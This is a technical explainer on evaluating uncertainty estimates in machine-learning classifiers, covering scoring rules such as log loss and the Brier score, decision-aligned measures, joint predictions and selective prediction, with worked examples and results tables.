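Many users don't need the posterior. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that test log-likelihood may be a good measure when the goal is to predict new cases, and that arguments for acting on the exact posterior usually assume the model is correct. For a single decision, the average prediction is enough. For example, *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) defines the best action by one predicted distribution, so the two ensembles in the table would lead to the same choice.

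This reply is weaker when a person can learn between decisions. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, give an example with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the next flip. A player has 100 flips and wants as many heads as possible. Flipping the fair coin every time gives 50 heads on average. Trying the unknown coin once, and keeping it only if it lands heads, gives 100 heads half of the time and 49.5 on average otherwise, or about 75 overall. The player has to know that the uncertainty about the unknown coin is epistemic to see that it is worth trying.

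### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The most common test of epistemic uncertainty is whether it rises on inputs unlike the training data. Researchers pair a random familiar input with a random unfamiliar one and measure how often the unfamiliar one gets the higher uncertainty. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

This test can separate methods that perform similarly on familiar data. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared methods for networks trained on ImageNet. Deep ensembles clearly beat a single network at recognising close-up textures and nature photographs as unfamiliar, but the single network was highly competitive at withholding the predictions most likely to be wrong. Deep ensembles also had the lowest NLLs after temperature scaling in the comparison by Ashukha and colleagues. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier found that mutual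 information was the best of their measures for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the test itself in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels applies, and an unfamiliar input may still clearly fit one of them. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog, and may be unsure about an ambiguous photograph of a cat.

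In principle, measuring disagreement between ensemble members avoids the second problem, because members can agree that a blurred photograph is a 50:50 case. It doesn't solve the first, because all the members may make the same mistake about the aeroplane. Li and colleagues illustrate the underlying difficulty with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a detector based on these features ranked only 53.7% of pairs correctly. *Position* (2025), on why methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are incomplete, lists bias among five sources of this uncertainty. Ensemble members that share a bias can agree and still be wrong.

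A good result also shows only that unfamiliar inputs get higher uncertainty than familiar ones, not that the amount of uncertainty is right for either group.

### Predicting several labels together

Another approach applies the log loss to several outcomes jointly. For two flips of the same coin, an ensemble whose members all give heads a probability of 0.5 assigns 0.25 to each of the four possible sequences. An ensemble in which half the members give heads a probability of 0 and half give it 1 assigns 0.5 to two heads, 0.5 to two tails, and 0 to a mixed result. If the coin lands heads twice, the first ensemble has a joint loss of 1.386 and the second 0.693. If the results are mixed, the second has an infinite loss. Either ensemble can therefore have the lower joint loss, depending on whether the uncertainty comes from the randomness of each flip or from not knowing the coin's bias.

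*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) points out that an ordinary network can make joint predictions only by multiplying its separate predictions, which treats all its uncertainty as noise. The Neural Testbed compares other methods with such a network on simulated two-class problems. The table shows how much each method's average log loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

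| Method | Accuracy | One label | Ten labels together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Sampling from the posterior (SGMCMC) | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The fourth method adds a fixed random network to each ensemble member, which keeps the members different where data are scarce. Its loss on single labels equals that of the single network, but its joint loss is about a quarter lower. Osband and colleagues then used the methods to choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. They left out the sampling method because it was too slow. The amount of reward each method missed correlated strongly with its joint loss on the simulated problems, but not significantly with its loss on single labels.

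Joint scores are harder to use on inputs with many dimensions, because ten inputs drawn at random are then so loosely related that their joint loss gives almost no information beyond their separate losses. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, solved this by picking two inputs at random and drawing all ten from those two, with repeats. On ten real datasets, including CIFAR-10, the methods they compared had similar losses on single labels after tuning but very different joint losses.

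Real datasets usually have only one label per input, so a repeated photograph has the same label each time. This favours a method that attributes uncertainty to missing knowledge, even where a second annotator might have chosen a different label. Simulated data don't have this problem, because the researcher can draw a new label for every repeat.

### Fitting both kinds of uncertainty with NLL

Although NLL ignores disagreement on any one case, it can still help calibrate disagreement across many cases. *JUCAL* does this for an ensemble that is already trained, using two constants:

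p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ softmax(((1 − c₂) f̄ + c₂ fₘ) / c₁)

Here fₘ is the logit vector of member m and f̄ is the members' average. The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature applied to each member, and mainly adjusts aleatoric uncertainty. The constant c₂ moves the members' logits away from their average if above 1 and towards it if below 1. The method chooses the values of c₁ and c₂ that give the lowest NLL on held-out cases.

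Suppose an ensemble of two members classifies two photographs. On the first, both members put the cat logit 2 above the dog logit. On the second, one puts it 3 above and the other 1 above. The average probabilities for cat are 0.881 and 0.842. Setting c₂ to 3 leaves the first at 0.881 and lowers the second to 0.631. A single temperature applied to the averaged prediction could also lower the second to 0.631, but it would reduce the first to about 0.655. If held-out cases where the members disagree have more errors than the average confidence implies, raising c₂ lowers the NLL, so minimizing the NLL gives a larger c₂.

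*JUCAL* tests the method on ensembles of language models for text classification and reports NLLs up to 15% lower than those of existing calibration methods. On most datasets, ensembles of five models calibrated this way beat ensembles of 50 calibrated with a single temperature. When the training data grew tenfold, the estimated epistemic uncertainty of the 50-model ensembles fell on all six tasks, as it should, while the aleatoric estimates showed no consistent trend.

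The fitted constants still depend on the held-out cases. If those cases all resemble the training data, they give little evidence about how much the members should disagree on very different inputs. The method also needs some disagreement among the members. If they all make the same confident error, their logits equal the average, so c₂ has no effect.

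## Matching the score to the decisions made with the probabilities

A doctor who makes a single decision about each patient cares about the losses from those decisions. For two classes, a proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of such losses over many possible decisions, and the choice of rule determines the weights.

### From treatment costs to log loss

Suppose a classifier gives each patient a probability f of having a disease, and the doctor either treats the patient or does not. A correct decision has zero loss, and the two possible errors are a needless treatment and a missed case. If we scale the losses of the two errors to add up to one, a needless treatment has loss c and a missed case has loss 1 − c. For example, c is 0.1 if a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

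Treating has an expected loss of (1 − f)c, because the patient is healthy with probability 1 − f, and not treating has an expected loss of f(1 − c). Treating has the smaller loss when f is greater than c, so the doctor should treat whenever the probability of illness exceeds c. With c = 0.1, she treats a patient with a probability of 15% but not one with a probability of 5%.

The cost at a single c depends only on which side of c the probability falls, so it can't tell 15% from 60%. A score that can do so has to add up the costs over many values of c, each with a weight w(c):

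score = ∫₀¹ (cost at c) × w(c) dc

Log loss is the score with w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)). To check this, take a patient who has the disease. For every c below f, the doctor treats her and the cost is zero. For every c from f to 1, the doctor misses the case at a cost of 1 − c. The total is

∫ from f to 1 of (1 − c) / (c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ from f to 1 of dc/c = −ln f

For a healthy patient, the doctor makes an error when c is below f, with a loss of c. Integrating this loss with the same weight gives ∫ from 0 to f of dc/(1 − c) = −ln(1 − f), which is again the log loss.

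A constant weight of 2 gives a score of (1 − f)² for a patient with the disease and f² for a healthy one, which many papers call the Brier score for two classes. The version in the earlier tables counts this squared error once for each class, so it is twice as large and has a weight of 4, but it ranks classifiers identically. Putting all the weight on c = 0.5 gives the error rate.

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, explain that every proper scoring rule for two classes is a weighted sum of this kind, a result they trace to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. Ferrer and Ramos use the same interpretation to argue for proper scores. Schneider and colleagues apply it to more classes by letting the user decide separately for each class whether to flag a case as belonging to it. With a weight of 1/c for each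 class, the costs add up to minus the logarithm of the true class's probability.

### Extreme costs and confident errors

The weight for log loss is 4 at c = 0.5, about 11 at c = 0.1 and 101 at c = 0.01, and it grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. Log loss therefore gives the most weight to decisions in which one error is far worse than the other.

The table shows how one mistake affects a classifier's average score over 100 patients. In the first three rows, the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.95 for the other 99 patients, and only the size of the mistake changes. The last row shows a more cautious classifier that makes the same mistake.

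| True-class probability in 99 cases | True-class probability in the one error | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.081 | 0.0230 |
| 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.143 | 0.0249 |
| 0.95 | 0.000001 | 0.189 | 0.0250 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.127 | 0.0360 |

In the second row, the single error makes up 64% of the NLL and 80% of the Brier score. Lowering the probability of the true class for that error from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises the NLL by 77% but the Brier score by only 8%, because the error's Brier penalty was already close to its maximum. The cautious classifier beats the one in the second row on NLL but loses to it on the Brier score. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining several forecasts, notes that the two scores can rank methods differently because of the scores' weights.

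Suppose that in the second row's error, the classifier gave a patient who has the disease a probability of 0.0001. Her loss of 9.21 is the integral of 1/c from 0.0001 to 1, and each tenfold increase in c adds 2.30. Half of the loss comes from decisions with c below 0.01, where a missed case is at least 99 times as bad as a needless treatment. Those decisions account for only 2% of her Brier score. A doctor with c = 0.1 would make the same decisions with any of the classifiers in the first three rows, so all three would be equally useful to that doctor.

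There is a good argument for the log weights when someone doesn't know, even to an order of magnitude, how much worse one error is than the other. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the integral with the log-odds of c, ln(c/(1 − c)), in place of c, which makes the weight constant. Log loss therefore gives equal weight to every tenfold change in the ratio between the two errors, so the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 all count equally. The Brier score gives the second range about 20% of the weight of the first, and the third about 2%.

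Betting gives another argument for log loss. If a gambler bets all her money in every round, split among the outcomes in proportion to her probabilities, each round multiplies her money by the odds on the outcome that happened times the probability she gave it. Her total log loss is therefore exactly the difference between the logarithm of her final wealth and what it would have been if she had bet everything on the correct outcome each time.

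### Weights for a known range of costs

People often know roughly what their errors cost. Flores and colleagues cite an objection from medical statistics, where Melissa Assel and others argued that the Brier score averages over cost ratios no clinician would consider plausible. The objection applies more strongly to log loss. Flores and colleagues respond by adding up the costs only over a plausible range of cost ratios.

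Suppose doctors agree that the threshold c for ordering a biopsy lies between 0.05 and 0.20. With the log weights restricted to that range, a patient with the disease who gets a probability of 0.05 adds ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.386 to the score. A probability of 0.0001 would add the same amount, because no doctor with a threshold in that range would act differently. The restricted score is still proper, but it isn't strictly proper, since it ignores differences between probabilities on the same side of the range. If a hospital with c = 0.01 later adopts the classifier, the restricted score won't have measured the errors that matter most there.

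The weight can also follow a smooth curve instead of a sharp cut-off. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes a lopsided curve that reflects clinical costs. Buja and colleagues train with a loss whose weight is concentrated near the threshold that the user will apply. They expect this to help simple models such as logistic regression more than flexible ones, because simple models can't fit the probabilities well everywhere and so need to be accurate near the threshold. They also give a reason not to judge a training loss by its weights alone. Boosting, which builds a classifier out of many small ones, uses a loss with even more extreme weights than log loss, (c(1 − c)) to the power −3/2. It still works well in practice, which they think happens in spite of its loss.

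### Which measures rank models as the decisions do

Schneider and colleagues turn this into a test for any measure of uncertainty. They call a measure decision-aligned for a type of decision with an unknown parameter, such as c, if some fixed weighting of that parameter gives a weighted cost that always agrees with the measure. For any two sets of predictions for the same cases, the two must agree on which set is better or that the sets are tied.

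ECE can't be written as a weighted sum of the losses from treat-or-not decisions, whatever the weights. Suppose a bin contains two patients, one of whom has the disease, and the classifier raises its probability for one patient from 0.48 to 0.50. If the other patient's probability is 0.52, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.01. If it is 0.50, the ECE falls from 0.01 to 0. The loss from treating or not treating a patient doesn't depend on the probability the classifier gives another patient, so a weighted sum of these losses would change by the same amount in both cases.

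They also considered picking the k cases with the highest probabilities, as a recommender system does, and counting how many are positive. No standard measure passes for this decision. Halving every probability changes the NLL but leaves the same k cases chosen. The last type of decision is abstaining in regression, where a model either predicts a number and incurs the squared error as a penalty, or abstains and incurs a fixed penalty λ. The table shows their results.

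| Measure | Treat or not | Pick the top k | Abstain (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | Yes, weight 1/(c(1 − c)) | No | Only if all predicted variances exceed some minimum; weight falls as 1/λ² |
| Brier score | Yes, constant weight | No | – |
| Accuracy | Yes, all weight at c = 0.5 | Only when k is every case | – |
| Mean squared error | – | No | Only if the model never abstains |
| ECE and largest bin error | No | No | No |

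Even where NLL passes, they call its weights "pathological", because so much weight falls on decisions in which one kind of error does almost no harm and a trivial policy, such as treating everybody, would be good enough. They also object that the Brier score's constant weight is uninformative and that accuracy's weight is degenerate because it all falls on a single point.

They propose choosing the weighting explicitly instead. For treat-or-not decisions they use a bell-like curve that peaks at c = 0.1. The middle 90% of its weight lies between 0.033 and 0.364, which corresponds to counting a missed case as 1.7 to 29 times as bad as a false alarm. For a patient with the disease, the resulting score is 0.73 if the classifier gave her a probability of 0.05 and 0.83 if it gave her 0.0001 or less. They build similar measures for the other decisions, and all of them are proper.

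### The benchmark and the wind farm

To test the measures, they trained ten classifiers, from logistic regression to a deep ensemble, on each of five public datasets and repeated this 100 times with different splits. Each time they ranked the classifiers by every measure and by the actual cost of the decisions. They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and 0 if half of the pairs of classifiers are in the same order in both rankings. The table gives the median correlation for treat-or-not decisions.

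| Dataset | NLL | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Their measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Mushroom | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Their measure comes first on all five datasets, but it had an advantage because they drew the costs from the same curve that defines it. NLL still trails it by only 0.07 to 0.15, and a difference of 0.1 amounts to about two of the 45 pairs of classifiers. NLL also beats ECE on all five datasets and at least matches the Brier score on four. When they moved the peak of the actual costs to c = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 without changing their measure, it remained among the best aligned.

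NLL did much worse on the other decisions. For picking the top k, its correlation was 0.55 on the bank data and between −0.24 and −0.07 on the rest. The paper's own measure for this task was also unreliable, with a correlation of 1.00 on the mushroom data but only −0.11 to 0.24 on three other datasets. For abstaining in regression, the correlation ranged from −0.48 to 0.81 for NLL and from 0.33 to 0.92 for the paper's measure.

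Schneider and colleagues also studied a real market. At noon, the operator of a Belgian wind farm has to offer electricity for every hour of the next day, and any difference between the offer and the actual output is settled at a separate balancing price. If the forecast is too uncertain, the operator may do better to offer nothing. They trained ten regression models on data from June to November 2024, applied a published bidding rule to the models' forecasts for December, and compared each measure's ranking of the models with the money earned. To see how much the results depended on particular days, they resampled the 31 days 100 times.

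| Measure | Median rank correlation with payoff | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| ECE | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Their two measures | 0.16 each | −0.16 to 0.38 and −0.11 to 0.42 |

The study correctly concludes that none of the conventional measures has a stable positive relation to the payoff, but the intervals for its own measures also include zero. A correlation of 0.16 means that 58% of the pairs of models are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The study is weak evidence about classifiers in either direction because it covers one wind farm and one month, the payoff depends on prices as well as on the forecasts, and the NLL is the regression version.

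Their study of credit approval is closer to the subject. A bank loses 75% of the amount when a loan defaults and loses the profit when it refuses a good customer, so every customer has a different c. Their treat-or-not measure tracked the bank's costs best, although in one of the two datasets the customers' values of c differed strongly from the assumed curve.

### Are the log weights unreasonable?

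Schneider and colleagues are right that an improvement in NLL may come entirely from decisions that nobody in a given application will face. In the example of 100 patients above, the third classifier has more than twice the NLL of the first, but a doctor with c = 0.1 has no reason to prefer the first.

"Pathological" is too strong a word for NLL as a general measure, because although the weight grows without limit near c = 0, the costs there shrink. If a classifier is calibrated, acting on its probabilities can't cost more than treating everybody, which costs at most c per patient. All decisions with c below 0.01 together then add at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, to its expected NLL. They add a lot only when the classifier gives a tiny probability to things that happen more often than it states, which many users would want to know. For example, a blood bank that discards any donation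 with at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of infection works at c = 0.001, and a classifier that wrongly states 0.0001 for donations above that threshold would let infected blood through. Flores and colleagues also note that sensitivity to such risks may be desirable when one error is disproportionately costly.

Any replacement also builds in an assumption about the users. The curve that peaks at 0.1 gives only 0.6% of its weight to decisions with c above 0.5, where a false alarm is worse than a miss, as when a spam filter deletes wanted mail. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a badly or strategically chosen curve could favour particular models, and ask researchers to publish the one they use. They recommend keeping NLL but reporting it beside measures for at least two types of decision, and no longer treating it as the main evidence that a method is good.

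Log loss is a defensible default for a benchmark whose users are unknown. Once a team knows its costs to within a factor of about ten, a score weighted to that range will suit it better.

### When the model may abstain

In selective prediction, a classifier may reject the cases it is least sure about and leave them to a person. Researchers usually plot the average loss on the remaining cases against the share of cases rejected, and use the area under this curve as the score. Hofman and colleagues ask which measure of uncertainty to use when choosing the cases to reject.

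They prove that the classifier should reject the cases with the highest expected loss, using the same loss that will score the answers. However many cases remain, their average expected loss is lowest if they are the ones with the lowest expected losses. An ensemble can estimate each expected loss from its averaged prediction p:

| Loss on the answered cases | Uncertainty to rank by |
|---|---|
| Log loss | Entropy, −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ |
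| Brier score | 1 − Σₖ pₖ² |
| Errors | 1 − the highest probability |

The choice of measure can change which case is rejected first. Suppose there are five classes, and one case has probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) while a second has (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The chance of an error is 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so a user who counts errors should reject the first case. But the entropy is 0.69 for the first and 1.23 for the second, so a user who scores the answers by log loss should reject the second case. With two classes, all three measures rise as the confidence falls towards 50%, so they rank cases identically.

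In one experiment, a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) predicted the type of forest on a piece of land. Matching the uncertainty measure to the loss gave the best curve for each of the three losses, and the advantage was clearest when the loss counted errors. On CIFAR-10 the curves were almost the same, because the two most likely classes together held 98.9% of the probability on average, making the task nearly a two-class problem.

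The proof concerns total uncertainty, not epistemic uncertainty, which is the part due to limited knowledge. Many papers still test measures of epistemic uncertainty by using them to decide which cases to reject, which Hofman and colleagues call questionable. A hopelessly blurred photograph is worth rejecting even if every member of the ensemble agrees that it is a 50:50 case.

Epistemic uncertainty is the right quantity to use when a model chooses which examples a person should label next. In their experiments, the version based on errors did best at this. They suggest it works because a new label mainly shows which class is correct, and this version is zero whenever all the ensemble members agree on the most likely class, however much their probabilities differ.

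Schneider and colleagues point out that the area under a rejection curve isn't a proper score, so a model can do better in a comparison by exaggerating its doubt about answers that are probably wrong. If the cost of abstaining is known, a proper score is easy to construct. Suppose that referring a case to a specialist costs 5% as much as an error. The classifier should then answer only when its confidence is above 95%, and the average cost per case, counting both errors and referrals, is a proper score for that use.

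### From use to measure

Flores and colleagues sort measures by whether people decide about each case separately or have to pick a fixed number of cases, and by whether they know the costs in advance. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for two-class tasks at two of the conferences, appearing in more than half of the papers, while fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss. Accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad. They point out that in criminal sentencing, this would equate a wrongful imprisonment with a wrongful release.

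When the costs are known, they recommend net benefit, which comes from medical research:

net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × c/(1 − c)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, that c is 0.1, and that a classifier leads doctors to treat 80 of those 100 and 200 healthy people. The net benefit is 0.08 − 0.2 × 1/9 ≈ 0.058, the same as treating 58 patients with the disease and no healthy people. Treating everybody would give a net benefit of zero.

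The table extends their scheme to abstaining. As with NLL, anyone who plans to recalibrate a classifier should do so before scoring it.

| Use of the probabilities | Measure |
|---|---|
| Treat or not, with known costs | Net benefit, or the average cost, at that c |
| Treat or not, with costs known to lie in some range | A proper score restricted or weighted to that range |
| Treat or not, with even the order of magnitude of the cost ratio unknown | NLL |
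| Acting on the likeliest class, with all errors equally bad | Accuracy |
| Picking a fixed number of cases | Share of the picked cases that are positive |
| Picking a number of cases not yet decided | Share of pairs ranked correctly |
| Abstaining at a known price | Average cost of errors and abstentions |
| Abstaining on a share of cases not yet decided | Loss on the answered cases at several rejection rates, with uncertainty computed from the same loss |
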